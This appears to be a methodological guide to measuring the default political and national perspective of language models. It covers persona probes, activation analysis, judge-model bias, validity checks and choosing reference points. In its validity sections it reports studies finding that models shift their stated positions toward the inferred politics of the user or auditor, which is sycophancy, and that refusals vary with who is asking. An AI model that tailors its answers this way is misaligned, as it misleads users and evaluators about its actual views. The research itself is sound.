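Even this improvement may not come from leaving out unwanted explanations. An answer with one requested explanation and two unwanted ones has an exclusion score of 1/3. If the documents help the model add the second requested explanation, the score rises to 2/4, although both unwanted explanations remain. This could account for the improvement, since inclusion rose for all four models.

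The models would probably score better on plainly worded requests. Kim and Kim had a model write the questions and told it to hint at the perspective without naming it. One question asks how three biological processes are related, "focusing on the essential resources one process provides for another". This makes it much harder to tell what to leave out than when a student asks for economic causes only. The researchers respond that explicitly telling the models to exclude other perspectives barely helped, and that scores were no better on questions where three annotators agreed that the unwanted explanations were valid and distinct. They haven't tested human experts, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The models are also about a year old.

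An evaluator can use the two scores without the benchmark. Before using a model's response to "answer as country A's diplomat" as a reference, they can list the main claims of each side, A and B, and count how many of each appear in the response. If many of B's claims appear, the model hasn't fully adopted A's viewpoint.

### When the persona is a caricature

Using a persona as a reference assumes that the model's version of a group resembles the group, but the two may differ. When Garassino and colleagues had ChatGPT imitate politicians, its speeches contained more loaded presuppositions than the politicians' own speeches.

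Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared personas with real people on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They had Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer each question 500 times as a member of each of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, and 500 times with no persona. For nine of the ten groups, the personas brought the answers closer to those of real people in the group. But they also reduced the variety of the answers, which was already too low, and often produced one stereotyped answer repeatedly.

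By this measure, a caricature of a group can be as far from the real group as its opponents are. In the earlier example, suppose a model told to answer as group A chose "strongly agree", the group's most popular answer, every time. Its alignment with the real group A would be only 0.67, the same as group B's alignment with group A.

The tenth group was liberals, defined in the survey as respondents who placed themselves on the left of a left–right scale. Phi-3's answers with no persona were at least as close to real liberals' answers as its answers when playing a liberal. Measuring only the distance between the default and the liberal persona could therefore have made the default seem less liberal than it was.

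Personas can also become too similar to one another. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) described people to several models in increasing detail, starting with age and gender and then adding education, a decision-making style and a personal background. They measured the distance between the personas in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Adding detail shrank the average distance by 23% to 59%, depending on the model, when it should have made the personas more distinct.

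This kind of collapse would weaken the probe. Suppose the model plays both groups from the earlier example too much alike:

| Compared with the default (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | Answers | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Real group A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Real group B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.47 |
| Model playing group A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.97 |
| Model playing group B | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.90 |

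The default clearly leans towards A when compared with the real groups, but it looks close to both when compared with the simulated ones, and the gap falls from 0.33 to 0.07. The evaluator might report that the model is balanced when the problem is that it can't answer as group B would.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared answers, because a distance between activations doesn't prove that the answers converge. They took pairs of groups that disagree strongly in real data on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the look of websites, and checked whether the pairs that disagreed most in reality also disagreed most in simulation. The best correlation was 0.30, on OpinionQA, and several were negative, including GPT-4o's −0.37 for websites.

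These correlations may exaggerate the failure. The researchers selected pairs that were already far apart, and a correlation tends to be weaker when every case comes from one end of the range. They also defined groups by up to four characteristics, and a group with few members can look extreme by chance. Still, a model that captured the differences well should have done better. Simulating education and gender worked fairly well in some tasks, but adding political identity often made the simulation worse. This is a problem for measuring default perspective, because most evaluators would want to use political identity.

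A persona can strongly change a model's answers without bringing them closer to those of the real group. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In a comparison with human surveys, the version that responded more strongly to personas sometimes matched the real groups less well. Making its answers less extreme mostly fixed this, except where the model had put the groups in the wrong order. For example, if a model's personas show young people supporting a policy more than old people do, and the reverse is true, rescaling the answers won't make the personas a reliable reference.

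Zhou and colleagues also found that the effects of a persona often changed with the wording of the prompt or with the model. An evaluator should therefore word each persona in several ways and measure its effects separately for each model.

Where survey data exist, the evaluator can check the personas directly by calculating the alignment between each persona and each real group. The simulated group A should be closer to the real A than to the real B, and the reverse should hold for the simulated B. A persona that fails shouldn't serve as a reference. Even a persona that passes on single questions may not reproduce the relationships between answers to different questions. In real populations, groups that score high on one question tend to score high on certain others, and Phi-3's personas reproduced this pattern poorly (a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.999 between two random halves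 of the real data).

There may be no suitable survey for a conflict between governments. If so, official statements from each side are a better reference than a model's imitation of a patriot, because they at least come from the governments involved.

### Looking inside the model

In principle, an evaluator could look for the default in a model's activations instead of its answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for character rather than politics in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five system prompts. A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest to give each role a position. They did the same for each model's ordinary answers.

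They then looked for the main ways the positions differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as the bard and the ghost, to professional ones, such as the reviewer and the consultant. The default was almost at the professional end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles. On the other main dimensions, it was in the middle region. The roles most similar to it included the generalist, the interpreter and the synthesiser. The researchers call the direction from the average role to the default the Assistant Axis.

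A model without a persona has a particular character of its own, rather than being a blank or an average of all the characters it can play. Conversations with emotionally distressed users, or about the model's own workings, moved the models away from that character, so a test that asks one question in a fresh conversation would miss any change in viewpoint that came with this drift.

But the axis doesn't measure which side a model's answers favor. The roles were characters and occupations, not parties or governments, and an interpreter can work for either side in a negotiation. The default's position also depends on the list of roles, and a list with fewer roles like ghost and more like accountant might have put it nearer the middle. In ordinary chats, the dimensions that separate the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The researchers think much of the rest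 reflects the content and grammar of the answers, which would include a good deal of the framing.

An evaluator could adapt the method by computing positions in the model's activations for a Chinese diplomat, an American diplomat and several diplomats from uninvolved countries, then checking which is nearest to the default on questions about Taiwan. These would still be the model's own portrayals of the diplomats, so they could be caricatures in the activations as easily as in the text. The evaluator would also have to show that a default nearer to one diplomat produces answers closer to the stance of that diplomat's country.

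## Judging whether the measurements are valid

A reliable score can still be invalid, so an evaluator should measure the same property with a second method that is prone to different errors. The table lists the errors each method is prone to.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Typical false alarm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance detection | The side an answer takes on a stated issue | One side's assumptions inside a balanced answer | Counting a well-supported factual conclusion as taking a side | Low: a judge model and a human check |
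| Framing analysis | How an answer defines a problem and whom it blames | Framing that the reference text shares | Treating an accurate account of a lopsided event as slanted | High: a codebook and at least two trained coders |
| Presupposition and setting tests | Contested claims, or one country's rules, taken for granted | Slant in the choice of facts | Blaming the model for an assumption in the user's question | High for political claims, low for country questions with an answer key |
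| Pronoun and loyalty tests | Speaking for an institution, or treating it more gently than others | Impersonal partisanship, and loyalties that all the models share | Counting a "we" that the user or operator asked for | Low for pronouns, high for loyalty |
| Source audits | Which sources an answer cites or believes | Authorities it follows without citing them | Mistaking a large supply of one side's pages for a preference | Medium: someone has to save the search results |
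| Perspective-taking probes | Which named viewpoint the default most resembles | Viewpoints that aren't on the list | A poor imitation of a group that happens to resemble the default | Low where survey data exist, otherwise high |

Stance detection is the best place to start. It needs few resources, works on ordinary written answers and gives dependable results when a model leans heavily to one side. A difference of a tenth or two between models means little, because the wording of a supposedly neutral prompt can change the score by more than that.

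Framing analysis reveals more, but coders disagree too often for researchers to rank models with it. It is most useful for examining a few events closely, preferably with the parties' names swapped.

The setting test, which looks for an assumed country, is the easiest of these methods to trust when it has an answer key. Testing for political presuppositions is slower and depends on the evaluator's list of contested claims. It is still worth doing for a model that scores as neutral, because it can catch a phrase like "the wolf problem" in an answer that takes no side on the wolf hunt.

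If a model refers to a government as "we" without being prompted to, that is strong evidence of an institutional voice, but the absence of "we" is almost no evidence of independence. Comparing how models treat their own and other institutions takes more work than this pronoun test and is usually worth it.

Citation counts alone are weak evidence of preference. Changing the label on an unchanged text often takes less work than a full audit and gives a clearer answer. Perspective-taking probes are worth running when real survey answers or official statements can represent each side. If the only reference is the model's own description of each side, the probe is the weakest of the six methods, because both things being compared come from the same model.

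### Convergent and discriminant validity

A measurement has convergent validity if different methods give similar results for the same property. It has discriminant validity if one method doesn't give the same score to different properties. For example, two thermometers should show the same temperature, and neither reading should rise when only the humidity does.

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 models for economic lean, from left to right, and for loyalty to their home government. The evaluator measures both properties with an agree-or-disagree questionnaire, then has a judge model rate both in written answers. These are two of the correlations across the models:

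| Scores compared | What a valid method would give | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic lean by questionnaire and by written answers | A high correlation | 0.30 |
| Economic lean and loyalty, both by questionnaire | A low correlation, unless the two really go together | 0.70 |

A model's questionnaire score for loyalty predicts its questionnaire score for economic lean much better than the written answers do. The questionnaire scores therefore seem to reflect mostly the questionnaire. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much:

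score = property + method + noise

If the two properties are unrelated and each part of the formula contributes equally to every score, the correlation between two scores equals the share of variation they have in common. The property accounts for 30% of the variation and the method for 70%.

That leaves nothing for noise, which is implausible, so the properties are probably related. If their true correlation is 0.4, that correlation accounts for 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 of the second result. The method's share is then 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58, still almost twice the property's share of 0.30, and noise makes up the remaining 0.12.

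A habit of agreeing could make a model score as both right-wing and loyal, if agreement counts as right-wing on most of the economic items and as loyal on most of the others. Rewording half the items so that agreement counts the other way would remove much of the effect.

Before discarding the questionnaire, the evaluator should check whether the written answers are simply noisy. Noise limits how well two methods can agree:

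highest possible correlation = √(reliability of method 1 × reliability of method 2)

Suppose repeat runs correlate at 0.90 for the questionnaire and 0.40 for the written answers. The highest possible correlation between the two measures is then √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60, so an observed correlation of 0.30 is half of what perfect agreement would produce. Collecting more answers per model would raise the limit.

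Twenty models is also a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.16 to 0.66 for the first correlation and from 0.37 to 0.87 for the second, so they overlap. The true uncertainty is larger if several of the models come from one developer and resemble each other. The evaluator has good reason to distrust the questionnaire but can't yet say exactly how inaccurate it is.

### Controls that should show no effect

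A control case helps with discriminant validity by showing how high a score a method gives when the property is absent. Abboud and colleagues used friendly and fictional countries as controls in their name-swapping test. Two of their models had similar total scores for uneven treatment, on a scale from 0 to 15, but the scores were no longer similar after the researchers subtracted the control scores.

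| Model | Countries in conflict or tension | Control countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's score reflects general inconsistency, which also appears when the countries are made up. Qwen's unevenness depends much more on which countries are involved.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used a question about pineapple on pizza as a control. In 7,500 scripted conversations, users revealed a political identity and then asked one of six AI systems about pizza, abortion, Catalan independence, climate change or Nazism. All six systems moved towards the user's opinion on pizza. If one of them takes no side on abortion, it is therefore capable of agreeing with users but doesn't do so on that subject.

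In the same experiment, refusals depended on who was asking. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, so an average of its stated positions would mostly reflect its answers to strongly conservative users.

### What happens when researchers compare methods

The Political Compass Test is poorly documented, so Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared it with political items from the World Values Survey. They put 89 statements from the two questionnaires to 11 models, using 30 combinations of wording and instructions, and mostly let the models answer in their own words. For the left-wing and the right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. They then combined the results:

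lean = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

A model that agreed with everything would score (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so a habit of agreeing doesn't look like a political position.

GPT-3.5 leaned further left on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey, and the Political Compass Test also exaggerated the cultural lean of several other models. GPT-4 scored close to the centre on both. The two questionnaires ranked the models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 for economic lean and 0.60 for cultural lean (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). If no models tied, this means they put 47 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order on economics and 44 on culture.

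Calling the result "exaggerated" assumes that the World Values Survey gives the right answer. The survey is the better questionnaire because its designers documented and tested it, but they tested it on people rather than language models. The items are also hard to compare. In the researchers' own example, GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass Test that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support, and with the World Values Survey that the government should do more to provide for everyone. The researchers treat these as opposites, but many voters would accept both statements. The models are now obsolete, so the comparison's method is still useful but its scores are not.

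Agreement between two questionnaires is limited evidence of convergent validity because they share a format. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the Political Compass Test, a Pew Research Center typology quiz and 1,540 items from Pew's opinion surveys. All six leaned left on all three. The researchers then selected the 500 survey items on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and added one sentence saying who was asking.

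| Who is asking | Share of items on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70% to 77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume that an unidentified person asking a question wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models which option that person wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the person described themselves as progressive. In a separate test, the models guessed who was asking, and 94% of the guesses named a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

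They also report that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right for the Republican (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak support for their explanation, because there are only six models and the researchers calculate each shift by subtracting the starting score. An error that makes a model look too left-wing at the start therefore also makes its shift look too large. The shift itself is still much too big to dismiss. The three questionnaires give consistent results for a real but narrow default, which is how models answer a stranger who sounds like a pollster.

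Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Voting on a particular law is closer to a practical decision than agreeing with a slogan is. However, Swiss moderates may not be moderate by another country's standards.

### Models' ratings and their own summaries

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine models label political news with how they summarise it. The models first labelled 12,000 articles as left, centre or right. They then summarised another 1,000 articles under four instructions: to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro labelled all the summaries.

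The models were poor at labelling. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched AllSides' reference labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most models used "centre" too often. Gemini also labelled many of the deliberately slanted summaries as centrist, and Kennedy and colleagues conclude that a collapse towards the centre affects both tasks.

The conclusion that the models write centrist summaries may be right, but the scoring could also produce this pattern. Gemini, which scored the summaries, was among the models that overused "centre" when labelling articles. If it does the same with summaries, it will label them centrist even when they aren't.

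Its results for the faithful summaries have a similar problem. Gemini's label matched the original article's label for only 38% to 44% of them, depending on which model wrote the summary. Most of the mismatch probably comes from Gemini's labelling errors, and little from the summaries losing the articles' slant. Gemini's agreement score on the original articles (0.205, where 0 is chance) implies that it labelled only about 47% of those correctly.

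The two tasks also ranked the models differently. Claude was the best at labelling, while Grok 4 was the best at writing with a requested slant, with 95% of its left-leaning summaries and 83% of its right-leaning ones labelled as intended. Recognising slant and producing it on request are different abilities, so the difference in rankings isn't a failure of convergent validity. Neither ability measures default perspective. The faithful summaries come closest, and a fair test of them would need human labels or several judges.

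### The scorer's point of view

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model with these biases, used as a judge, would report a left-wing lean in a neutral chatbot and overlook a far-right one.

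Researchers usually check judges' scores against human ratings. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the average score from three judges with the average from three people on 100 answers. The correlation was 0.626, so the judges' scores accounted for about 39% (0.626²) of the variation in the human scores. The researchers deliberately chose the type of answer on which the judges agreed least, so the correlation would probably be higher for a random sample. The human raters were volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, and the researchers don't report how well the raters agreed with one another.

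A correlation of 0.626 is too low to trust the score of a single answer. It can be good enough for an average over hundreds of answers, since random errors tend to cancel, but averaging does not remove a consistent slant in the judge's scores.

Fu and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by studying changes. They scored each model's answer to a neutral news item, scored its answer again after adding the user's identity or opinion, and took the difference. If a judge rates everything two points too far left, subtracting removes the error. But it doesn't remove random errors. If the typical random error in each score is 1 point, the typical error in the difference is √2, or about 1.4 points. This would help explain why pairs of judges agreed closely on the starting scores (at least 0.91) but much less on the changes when the user gave both an identity and an opinion (0.38 to 0.76). Subtraction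 also fails if the judge's slant depends on the content, for example if it is harsher on right-wing arguments than on neutral text.

Using several judges does not fully solve the problem either. DeepSeek was the outlier in Chalkidis's panel, and the panel agreed least on Russia and Ukraine, but the scores give little evidence that the Chinese judge favoured Moscow. On a scale from −2 to +2, DeepSeek's scores on the war were on average 0.04 points closer to the Russian side than the panel's. Its shift towards the United States and Israel in the conflict with Iran was the same size. The largest difference in any setting was 0.32.

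Chalkidis also left out the 2% to 3% of answers on which no two judges agreed, and he says the mixed panel only mitigates the problem. Suppose each of three judges gives the wrong yes-or-no label 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three make the same errors because they learned from similar training text, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes the result look reliable. He checked his judges only against one another, so their high agreement can't rule out shared errors.

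In Abboud and colleagues' study, the ranking of the models is much safer to quote than any model's score, because it depends less on the choice of judge. Their second judge, GLM-4.7, scored the models 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 did. For most of the models, that gap is larger than the difference between countries in conflict and the controls. But the two judges ranked the models almost identically (0.93), and their scores supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons.

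They also had two people rate 50 pairs of answers, half chosen at random and half because the judges disagreed about them.

| Raters compared | All 50 pairs | Random half |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude and the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 and the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The random half shows how well a judge does on typical answers, and the difficult half shows where it fails. Publishing results from only one half could make the same judge look good or bad, depending on which half was chosen.

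Some properties may be too subjective for this approach. Debevc and colleagues report that the judge models they tried didn't agree reliably on subjective features of answers. If a property is too subjective, the evaluator should ask a simpler question, such as whether an answer names who killed the victims instead of whether it is fair. A simpler question usually improves agreement but covers less of what the evaluator wanted to know.

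A few handwritten answers whose slant is known, including a balanced one, also help to test the judge. A judge that scores the balanced answer +0.5 is probably slanted itself. Subtracting 0.5 from all its scores would be a crude correction, because the error may differ on other topics or in longer texts.

### Choosing a reference point

Even if answers are scored perfectly, the scores have to be compared with something. Suppose a model's answers about the wolf hunt average −0.5, slightly in favour of allowing it. In the region, 70% of residents support the hunt and 30% oppose it. A panel of biologists has concluded that the hunt wouldn't reduce the number of sheep killed.

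| Reference point | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Population | If supporters count as −2 and opponents as +2, residents average −0.8 | The model favours the hunt less than residents do |
| Expert text | The biologists' report | The model makes too much of the case for the hunt |
| Equal treatment | Speeches the model writes for each camp | The speeches are equally good, so the model is even-handed |
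| Users' perception | Ratings by readers | Farmers find the answers hostile, and city residents find them too friendly to hunters |

All four results can be correct because they measure different things. An evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the scores can reach almost any conclusion.

Comparing a model's answers with a population's shows whose opinions the model shares, but not what the model should say, because a majority can be wrong about facts or unfair to a minority. The evaluator also has to choose the population, and residents of the capital might give a different average answer from residents of the region.

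An expert text works best for questions that specialists can settle, such as how many sheep wolves kill. Experts have no special authority over how much a sheep is worth compared with a wolf. They can also share a national or professional outlook, and a rating of news outlets has the same weakness.

Equal treatment is the most useful reference point for conflicts between countries or parties because it can be measured without agreeing on who is right. However, the cases compared must be alike, and a model can score well by being equally unhelpful to both sides. In Abboud and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B had the best score for countries in conflict, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario.

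Users' perception is the only one of the four that shows whether readers notice a slant. In the largest study of it, by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, producing 180,126 ratings (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

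In the results published in May 2025, Google's models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. In a run later that summer, xAI's Grok seemed the furthest left, as Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025). Companies had released new models in the meantime, so the change doesn't necessarily mean the ratings are unreliable.

Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade their own models, and says that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. Having another company's model check the grades, as Anthropic did, addresses the concern about self-interest, but that model's ratings may still differ from the public's. Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers they considered unslanted, and concludes that Americans mostly want neutral answers. This is plausible, but the same people rated both slant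 and quality. Someone who dislikes an answer may call it both biased and bad, which would produce the same result.

Readers also can't report a slant when they share the assumption behind it. An American might see nothing unusual in "call 911", so the study would need raters from several countries to detect an American default. An answer that readers perceive as slanted may also still be correct, and an answer can fail by being too neutral. Hall gives an example from 2024, when Google's Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes had.

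For most evaluations, equal treatment is the best main reference point, with an expert text or official record for the factual parts. Public opinion and readers' ratings are useful additions. If two reference points give different results, the evaluator should publish both.

### A checklist for reporting a result

- **Property and reference point.** Say what the score measures and what counts as a departure, and choose both before running the test.
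- **System.** Give the model version, date, language, system prompt, and memory and search settings. Say whether the test used the finished product or the API.
- **Prompts.** Publish them all, including the neutral versions and the matched pairs.
- **Scores.** Show how the answers were distributed as well as the average, and report refusals separately for each topic and type of user.
- **Scorer.** Name the judge models and publish their instructions. Report their agreement with people on random and difficult answers, topic by topic.
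- **Validity checks.** Include a second method for the same property and a control that should show no effect.
- **Uncertainty.** Repeat the test, give confidence intervals and say how far the result changes with another judge or wording.
- **Claim.** Name the topics, languages and settings that the result covers. "Favoured the hunt in English answers to 200 neutral questions" is a claim that someone else can check.
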